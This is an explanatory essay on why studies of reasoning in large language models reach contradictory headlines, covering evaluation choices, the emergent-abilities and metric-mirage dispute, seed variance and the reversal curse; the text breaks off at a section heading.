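# Why research on reasoning in language models keeps producing contradictory headline findings

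## How a finding about reasoning is produced, and where two findings can part

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text. Since about 2022 researchers have been trying to find out how far these models can also reason, which includes drawing conclusions, combining facts and working out plans, and their headline findings contradict each other. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that appear only in large models and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such leaps may be a by-product of how researchers measure, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that these models cannot plan by themselves,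 while *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the newest ones compete with the best dedicated planning software. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reported a "complete failure" to combine separately learned facts without written steps, but a later version of the paper called models "undeniably capable" of this kind of reasoning.

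Two teams can run nearly the same experiment without making a mistake and still publish opposite conclusions, because each makes a long series of choices in getting from a model to a claim about what models can do. Describing those choices requires a few terms.

### The working vocabulary

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the network over a vast body of general text and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and researchers often use it to teach the model a particular fact. Someone can also put a fact in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model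 then uses the fact in-context, with its weights unchanged.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the reasoning happens. A model can write out its steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can answer at once, so that any reasoning is latent, taking place inside the network. This affects which problems the model can solve. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass through the network, and that each token it writes before answering extends what it can compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 build on this. Their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before they answer, mostly by reinforcement learning that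 rewards answers that can be checked and are correct.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare models, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. "Reasoning" has no equally precise definition. In her autumn 2024 essay *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats it as an umbrella term for deduction, induction, analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. She adds that it normally implies abstraction, so someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers, not just 23 and 37.

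### An invented experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models can work out an order from clues. She plans 200 puzzles about five people in a queue. In one, Eva is last, Cleo stands directly behind Ana, Dov stands directly behind Cleo, and Ben is somewhere ahead of Ana. The model has to list all five from front to back, and the right answer is Ben, Ana, Cleo, Dov, Eva. Real papers differ on the same choices she faces.

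She already made one of these choices when she settled on this task. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, write that studies of failure typically begin with a simple, intuitive test that turns up a glaring error, which then motivates a larger evaluation. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how common they are.

The result also depends on the model's training data. If she copies her puzzles from a website, the pretraining data may have included them and their solutions, and a high score would then measure memory. Researchers call this contamination. If she writes new puzzles, she still has to decide how to give the model the clues. She can put them in the prompt, or she can fine-tune the model on them as separate statements and later ask for the order without repeating them. In the second case, the model has to retrieve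 each clue from its weights before combining them. A model could pass the prompt version and fail the fine-tuned one, and a paper on either result might be titled "Can language models work out an order?"

Next she picks a model. A small one may fail where a large one succeeds, and a failure from early 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even two training runs with the same recipe can turn out differently, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. She also has to decide what counts as "the model". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates the language model from its harness, the code around it that constructs prompts, processes answers and calls outside tools. With a harness that runs code, the model could write a few lines that try all 120 possible queues. Some reviewers would accept that as reasoning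 about order, and others would say it only shows that the model can program.

The wording of the prompt can reverse the result by itself. "Reply with five names and nothing else" tests latent reasoning, while "think step by step" tests written reasoning. Worked examples matter too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

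The model's answer also depends on chance. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a second run may produce a different answer. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly on each independent try has a 97% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries, so a paper could report either number for the same model. Length limits can also change the result, because a model that reaches its token limit while still working on the problem returns no answer, and the scoring program marks it wrong.

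The same answers can get very different scores depending on the metric. Suppose that in every puzzle the model swaps two neighbours and gets the rest of the five-person queue right. Its score is 0% if only a complete order counts as correct. If the metric counts correctly ordered pairs, its score is 90%, because five people make ten pairs and the swap spoils only one. The chance baseline also depends on the metric. Random guessing finds the complete order once in 120 attempts on average, but gets half of the pairs right. A score of 60% is therefore far above chance for complete orders but only slightly above it for pairs.

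Suppose she requires complete orders and the model solves 120 of the 200 puzzles. That 60% average could come from a model with a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, or from one that solves every puzzle whose clues run from front to back and none of the others. Song and colleagues class performance that seems adequate but is unstable as a separate failure from inability, and an average alone cannot reveal it. With 200 puzzles, the 60% also has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

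She could then title the paper "Language models can infer order from clues", because the model solved 120 puzzles and guessing would have solved one or two. But a short program solves all 200, so the 80 puzzles the model failed to solve would also support the title "Language models fail at elementary ordering". Both titles leave out the model's name, the date, the prompt and the metric, so a reader who sees both will think that one of them must be wrong.

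### Four kinds of claim

Sorting claims by strength removes some of the apparent contradictions. "This model did it once" describes a single event. "Models can do it" requires at least one model and one set of conditions in which success is more than a fluke. "Models do it reliably" is a claim about rates, and it means little without a stated rate and range of problems. "No model can do it" covers every model and every prompt, including future models unless the claim is limited to a date.

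These claims require different evidence. One genuine success refutes "no model can", while one failure refutes only "models always do it", which hardly anyone asserts. Many failures make "no model can" more believable, but the next prompt or model may still succeed, so establishing the claim requires an argument from how the models work. Showing that models "reliably" succeed requires a high success rate over varied problems, and a single striking success is not evidence of that.

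Planning comes closest to a true contradiction. Kambhampati and colleagues reported low scores, but they also argued from the models' design that a system that takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". That argument also covers later models of the same design, so one that plans unaided would refute it. However, a footnote treats chain-of-thought prompts and training on written steps as changes to the original prompt or training, so a defender could say that the claim never covered reasoning models. Corrêa and colleagues summarize the older studies more mildly, as having established that models "cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks". This milder claim could be true of the models of its time and false of later ones, in which case the old and new findings would both be correct.

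The two-hop dispute concerns questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which require chaining two facts through an entity the question doesn't name, here John Lennon. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues wrote that models "lack a general capability" for doing this latently. Models without a general capability may still succeed in particular settings, and the 2024 version already described some. A reader who saw only the word "curse" would not have known it, but this finding is compatible with the claim that models are "undeniably capable", which requires success in only one setting.

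In the dispute over emergent abilities, by contrast, both sides can accept every recorded score. They disagree about whether an ability appears suddenly as models get larger, or improves steadily and only looks sudden because of the metric. Settling this requires measuring small models in other ways, rather than recording more successes by large ones.

### Right and wrong answers that mislead

A success refutes "cannot" only if it is genuine, and a scoring program cannot detect whether it is. A spurious success is a right answer that the model reaches by memory or a shortcut, without the ability the test is meant to measure. If every puzzle introduces the five people from front to back, a model can score 100% by copying the names in order of appearance, without any grasp of order. A spurious failure is a wrong answer caused by the test's setup rather than by a lack of the ability. For example,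 the prompt might not say which end of the queue comes first, so the model lists the right queue backwards, or the model might number the names when the scoring program requires commas.

Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. To rule out memorization, researchers invent material that no model can have read. But the more artificial the material, the less it resembles the pretraining data, and the harder it is to tell whether a failure comes from the model's reasoning or from the unfamiliar material.

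The pattern of a model's errors can help show how it reaches its answers. Mitchell describes a scheme by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, who list four ways a model can appear to reason and work out what each would predict. A model that repeats memorized patterns should do best on the forms of a task that are common in its training data. One that merely favours probable text should do best where the right answer is a likely string of words. A model that follows exact rules would be perfectly accurate on any form of the task, while one that follows rules but sometimes slips would become less accurate as the number of steps grows. This suggests testing the queue puzzles with nine people as well as five, and with strange names as well as familiar ones.

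### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long had a similar problem with people and animals, and they distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is able to do. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply it to machines. His examples include infants, who seem to know nothing of gravity because their poor motor control makes them drop their toys. Their knowledge shows when they watch a puppet show, because they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface.

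Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose humanlike knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while one who panics may fail an exam despite knowing the material. They object that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes and hardly ever to excuse failures. Mitchell noticed the opposite habit among optimists. Many people had taken models' success on school mathematics problems as proof of reasoning and asked for no further tests. When a 2024 paper reported that small changes to the problems lowered models' scores, optimists suggested that better prompts might fix it.

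The weak part of the definition is "ideal conditions". Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal computation many times before it answers. One test sentence is about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model prefers "jars" for the blank, and after more it prefers "glow sticks". It is natural to say that the model had the competence but needed more time. But any failure can be explained away by saying that conditions were not ideal, which makes the claim that models can do something as hard to refute as the claim that no model can is to prove.

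The claim that an obstacle is hiding a competence can be checked by naming the obstacle, removing it and testing again. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) offers one way to do this for grammar, which is to treat the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and separately asked models which sentence was better English. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results. Removing the obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tract is wrong for it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He picked up some words and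 short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone concludes that after such a test we can more safely say that the competence is missing.

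## Metrics and random seeds: the dispute over emergent abilities

The two sides in the dispute over emergent abilities largely agree on the recorded scores, so it is a good case for seeing how much a headline can depend on the metric. The random seed, a second source of disagreement, came up more slowly. Most of the graphs in the dispute show one training run per model size, and another seed might have given a different graph.

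### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

A language model's loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that come next, falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add training data, computation and parameters (the model's weights). Developers can measure these curves, known as scaling laws, on small models and extend them to predict the loss of large ones.

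Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then climbs well above it. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This definition implies both that the change is sharp and that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models.

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), citing a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, reports that a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. But the largest model is thirteen times the size of the second, by far the bigger of the two size increases, with no model in between, so these three results cannot show how steeply accuracy rose.

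On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some prompting techniques also helped only larger models. For example, asking for a chain of thought improved results on mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters.

One forecast on the list that went badly wrong concerned Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and one worked example in the prompt, scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, then beat chance without any such change.

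Wei and colleagues did not regard the thresholds as fixed. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, possibly because it had better training data, while two models more than twice its size did not. The thresholds moved further with later models. LLaMA-13B, from 2023, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. The sizes in the 2022 paper are therefore out of date, but its concept spread widely. *Emergence* (2025) reports that the paper has been cited more than 5,500 times.

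### How a smooth improvement can look like a leap

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use a few lines of algebra to argue that the metric makes a smooth improvement look like a leap.

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. When only one token is correct, the loss on it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. So p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

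Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of each other, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. A different metric, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Ignoring insertions and deletions, its expected value is L(1−p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens the two metrics look like this:

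| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Going from 0.2 to 0.5 removes one and a half errors from the average answer but adds only three percentage points of exact match, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 removes two errors and adds 56 points. Someone who sees only the exact-match scores would conclude that the ability was missing at first and then appeared, although the models had been improving throughout.

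Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.2, a model gets about one answer in 3,000 fully right, so it will almost always score zero on a test with 100 problems. Whether its accuracy is actually zero matters a great deal under a definition that requires an ability to be "not present".

The argument is slightly different for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is often a single letter. The usual metric gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 10% to 45% gains nothing, but a further rise to 55% earns the full point. The Brier score avoids this jump by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so every shift in probability changes the score. Lower scores are better.

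The independence assumption is false because an error in one digit of a sum often occurs with an error in the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and use the assumption only to get the rough shape of the curve. The power law is also only an illustration, and any smooth fall in loss would work.

### Testing the explanation on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and LaMDA

The first test used four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped sharply as the models grew. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily instead. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would explain. As the formula predicts,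 exact match fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

They had only published results for other models, so they turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, emergence appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of them, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. One would expect this if the metric causes the leaps, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often contributors used each metric. If most tasks with clear right answers use these two, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause.

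Schaeffer and colleagues could make a more direct comparison using LaMDA, a family of Google models, because its outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, replaced that metric with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

They also produced apparent leaps in ability on purpose. A small network that compresses and reconstructs photographs makes steadily smaller errors as it grows. When they counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the network seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images all at once. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in such networks, so the result shows that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap, though not that this happened in any particular language task.

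Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some sudden jumps in performance would appear by chance among the tens of thousands of combinations of BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families. Despite the word "mirage", they conclude only that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be artefacts of the analysis. They explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

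### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had already reported some of the relevant evidence in the appendix of their 2022 paper. The loss on six emergent tasks improved even among small models whose scores were stuck at chance, as it should if Schaeffer is right. But on three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score jumped. Wei and colleagues still found jumps when they scored emergent tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer.

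Jumps under partial-credit metrics are weaker evidence of emergence than they seem, because BLEU and ROUGE are themselves far from linear. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% made one version of ROUGE fall sharply. BLEU looks for matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. The bend in the loss curve is harder to attribute to the choice of metric, but it shows only that improvement sped up at a certain model size.

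A smooth metric can mislead in the opposite direction. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues tracked the loss on the correct options and on the wrong ones. Both losses fell together as the models grew, and they separated only around the size where accuracy rose. Until then, the models were getting better at assigning plausible probabilities to the options in general, but not at telling which one was right. The loss on the correct answer alone would have shown steady progress, but little of it was in the ability the test was meant to measure.

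Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued for emergence in a way that takes this problem into account. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to rise. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a smaller model could match a larger one by training on more text.

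Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold and rose after it. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this means little. With four options that are correct equally often, a model that puts all its probability on A every time has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model uses the question. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows that the model has stopped being overconfident, and only scores below 0.75 show any knowledge of the answers.

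They reinterpret the LaMDA result by the same reasoning, arguing that only the largest model in that test beats a uniform guess. They assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options, so this argument is weaker evidence than their own experiments. Those experiments show a real change in the rate of learning that remains under a continuous metric. But by their own description, the scores climb "gradually" after the threshold, so the change is milder than a sudden jump from no ability to mastery.

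Berti and colleagues question whether edit distance makes sense for scoring arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object to the graph that shows small models scoring above chance, because its logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

Both points are fair, but they weaken the explanation less than Berti and colleagues suggest. Schaeffer's formula predicts a steep rise in exact match, and the logarithmic axis is there to show that the small models' scores were not zero. Edit distance only has to show whether the models were getting more digits right before they got whole sums right, even if it is a poor measure of how useful an answer is. Exact match still matters to someone who needs correct sums, and for that person the leap in usefulness is real.

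Their third objection is to the emergence score, a formula from BIG-Bench that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for leaps. The score divides the difference between the best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is 8.5. Most people would call that a leap, but according to Berti and colleagues the cutoff was 100. Since percentages can differ by at most 100 points, a task could reach that cutoff only if its median step was one point or less. A rule this strict will miss many leaps. The objection does not affect the finding that two metrics account for over 92% of cases, because that finding comes from the hand-annotated list, not the score.

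*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) proposes another possible cause of flat averages. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions by difficulty. On easy questions, performance rose with model size, then fell, then rose again. On hard questions, it fell, then rose. Among the smaller models, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. It rose sharply once performance was rising on both.

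One hard question asked in which direction heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models tended to favour an answer that would be right without the negation. A model that has learned some physics but fails to account for "doesn't" may score worse on this question than one that has learned none, so scores can fall even as models learn. The metric again mattered for only some tasks. Using a continuous score based only on the probability of the correct option, Wu and Lo found smooth improvement on a set of questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

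### Hundreds of training runs instead of one

All of these arguments take the trained models as given and disagree about how to score them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* what would happen if someone trained the same model again with a different random seed.

The researchers could not afford to train hundreds of large models, so they began with small transformers and two artificial tasks. In the first task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and with hints that marked the position of each digit. The test used 40-digit numbers. At each model size, the researchers trained 200 models on addition and 250 on the second task, which involved counting. Within each group, the models differed only in their random seeds.

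At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common result, or mode, jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

An invented example shows how a gradual change in the chance of success can produce a sudden jump in scores. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%, but the most common score is 5% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. A researcher who trains one model at each size has about a one-in-three chance of getting two failures followed by two successes, which would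 look like a clear case of emergence. With other seeds, the jump would come earlier or later, or a larger model would score lower than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues found similar variation in their counting task, where one series of seeds produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, a continuous metric that is high if the model gets even one digit badly wrong. The results still formed two clusters, so exact-match scoring had not produced them. This is a problem for the view that a better metric will always smooth out the leap, since each model had either learned the method or not.

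This is equally a problem for the idea that models gain the ability at a certain size. The second cluster did appear abruptly, at three layers or, in a separate series, at two attention heads per layer (the components a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other). No run succeeded below that minimum. But the size at which most runs succeeded was well above it, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

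A test with English grammar gave a similar result. Small models had to turn statements into questions, for instance "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Their training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a wrong rule, which depends only on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, applying neither rule consistently. The six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

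To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. All runs of the larger model were already in the upper group at 10%.

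Here too, the split remained when performance was measured by loss on the test questions, and a statistical test made a single cluster very unlikely. The ordinary training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster. Two models can therefore have similar training loss, which developers watch during training, yet perform very differently on a particular task.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the leaps of 2022. The reinitialized models shared most of their starting weights, so they are only a substitute for independent pretraining runs. Much of the difference between the two groups was also in the ability to answer with a letter, which is a small part of what MMLU is supposed to test. Nobody has trained 80 copies of GPT-3 to test how many learn to add. The experiments do establish that a leap on a graph can appear even when the probability of a model learning the ability changes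 gradually with size, and that with only one run per size, no choice of metric can settle whether this is what happened.

### Sharp for one fact, smooth for a whole population

Experiments on memorizing facts show that accuracy can jump for reasons other than chance. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. When the researchers kept the proportion of biographies fixed and trained larger and larger models, accuracy on these facts stayed near zero and then rose sharply to over 60%. Accuracy also jumped when they raised the proportion. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training data, but got 80% of the facts right at 40%.

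More training did not help the models below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and its accuracy was still near zero. Gu and colleagues report that the transitions also appear in the loss on held-out text, so exact-match scoring is not the cause. They found a similar threshold when they replaced the biographies with simple math exercises on calculating the slope between two points.

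They explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces total loss, so a model should use its capacity for whatever reduces the loss most. The first patterns learned from web text reduce it a great deal, and later ones reduce it less and less. Learning a rare fact reduces it by a small, fixed amount that depends on how often the fact appears. In a small model, using capacity on web text always reduces the loss more, so the model learns none of the biographies. As the model grows, the benefit of learning further web patterns falls below that of learning a biography. All the biographies are equally common in the main experiment, so they become worth learning at the same model size.

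This also explains how a sudden change can go unnoticed. Facts in real text vary enormously in frequency, and each would have its own threshold. The average score on a benchmark covering thousands of facts could rise smoothly even if the model learned each one abruptly. Gu and colleagues expect the transitions to be less visible in mixed real-world data.

The same caution applies to the broadest study that found smooth improvement. Sun and Wang's 2025 analysis in *Neurocomputing* used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the leaderboard ran all its tests with the same public software and that its second version had results for 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and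 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. Performance changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that models in general acquire an ability at one particular size. It is weaker evidence on whether a particular model family improves in leaps. The models differ in their training data and fine-tuning, so any thresholds would lie at different sizes and the average would blur them. The statistical method also fits smooth curves to the data, so a sudden step would appear as a steep slope. Zhao's results suggest that averaging can hide leaps, since her group's mean scores rose much more smoothly than the typical run did.

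### Whether smooth means predictable

The dispute is still open as of October 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents emergent abilities alongside the mirage argument and calls their suddenness contested. Parts of both positions have held up. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in exact-match or multiple-choice accuracy is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model, and that small models often have more of an ability than a near-zero score suggests. Wei and colleagues were right that the usual scores can jump, and some transitions remain when researchers use continuous measures. The stronger claims on each side have held up less well, since better metrics do not remove every jump and an ability does not appear at one fixed model size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would not accept any of these curves as proof of emergence without evidence of a new mechanism inside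 the network.

The second half of the 2022 definition, that nobody could have predicted the abilities from smaller models, is a separate matter from sharpness. Schaeffer and colleagues tend to group "smooth, continuous, predictable" together, which is right for the formula, where anyone who knows p can calculate the score. But a forecaster has to estimate p for a model that does not exist yet, and exact match magnifies any error. If the forecast for p is 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, the predicted score on a five-token answer is 59% and the actual score is 77%. On a 50-token answer, the predicted score is 0.5% and the actual score is 7.7%, fifteen times as high. Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves for their six tasks but could not tell from them at what model size the scores would rise.

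Sharp changes can still be predictable. Gu and colleagues' explanation implies that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as a power of the model's size. They estimated the exponent as 1.28 from the loss on web text, then measured it directly as 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Someone who knows this relationship can predict roughly how large a model must be to learn a particular fact, even if the change is abrupt.

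Attempts to forecast leaps on ordinary benchmarks have had partial success. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and their combined forecast captured the coming rise better than a standard method. But they located the threshold by looking at where accuracy rose and chose the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had already seen, neither of which a real forecaster could do. Loss is also an incomplete guide. The loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found applies only to their training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others in which two models with matching loss performed very differently on later tasks.

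The best accuracy that models can reach on a task may be easier to predict than the score of a particular model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used leaderboard results to estimate this ceiling for various tasks, then checked the estimates against later models, some released near the end of 2025. The later models stayed within the estimated ceilings, except on the hardest category of a mathematics benchmark, where several exceeded them. Even a correct ceiling doesn't predict how far below it a given model will score. If Zhao and colleagues are right about how abilities vary between seeds, a forecaster could at most give a developer training a single large model the probability that it will acquire an ability and an estimate of how well it will perform if it does.

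## How the model learned the fact: the reversal curse

A model may be able to use a fact given in its prompt but not the same fact learned in training. The best-known case is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that need "B is A".

### The 2023 experiments

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, so the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. One fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, and thirty always with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that such statements can be reversed. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order in which it appeared. The researchers then asked the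 models about the first two groups in new wordings.

When the question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name for 96.7% of description-first facts and the right description for 50% of name-first facts. The second score is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly. When the order was reversed, the model scored 0.1% on description-first facts and 0% on name-first facts. Comparing the 96.7% with the 0% is fairer than the usual headline comparison with the 0.1%, because the 96.7% and the 0% both measure producing a name, while the 0.1% measures producing a long description. The gap is just as large.

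Exact-match scoring can miss partial knowledge, as it did for several supposedly emergent abilities, so Berglund and colleagues also used a continuous measure. They gave the models descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They tested 12 training runs, three at each of four model sizes. None showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

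Other training settings, a larger dataset and a different model family (Llama) did not help either. In a separate experiment, Llama models learned instructions for answering questions. They got over 80% right when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% when it gave the answer first.

The failure disappeared when the fact was in the prompt. Given a statement in one order and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed 100% of the name-first facts and 97% of the others. The larger models reversed all of them.

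The paper's most quoted numbers come from a test that asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a parent of a popular celebrity 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of a given parent in these pairs, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

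Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, so they assumed that it mostly named the celebrity before the parent. They also warn that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, and that a slightly different prompt might have raised the score. Llama models without such training had the same weakness, which makes the privacy explanation less likely. The Tom Cruise question is a poor test of newer models, because papers about the curse have printed the answer in both orders.

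### Why one order does not teach the other

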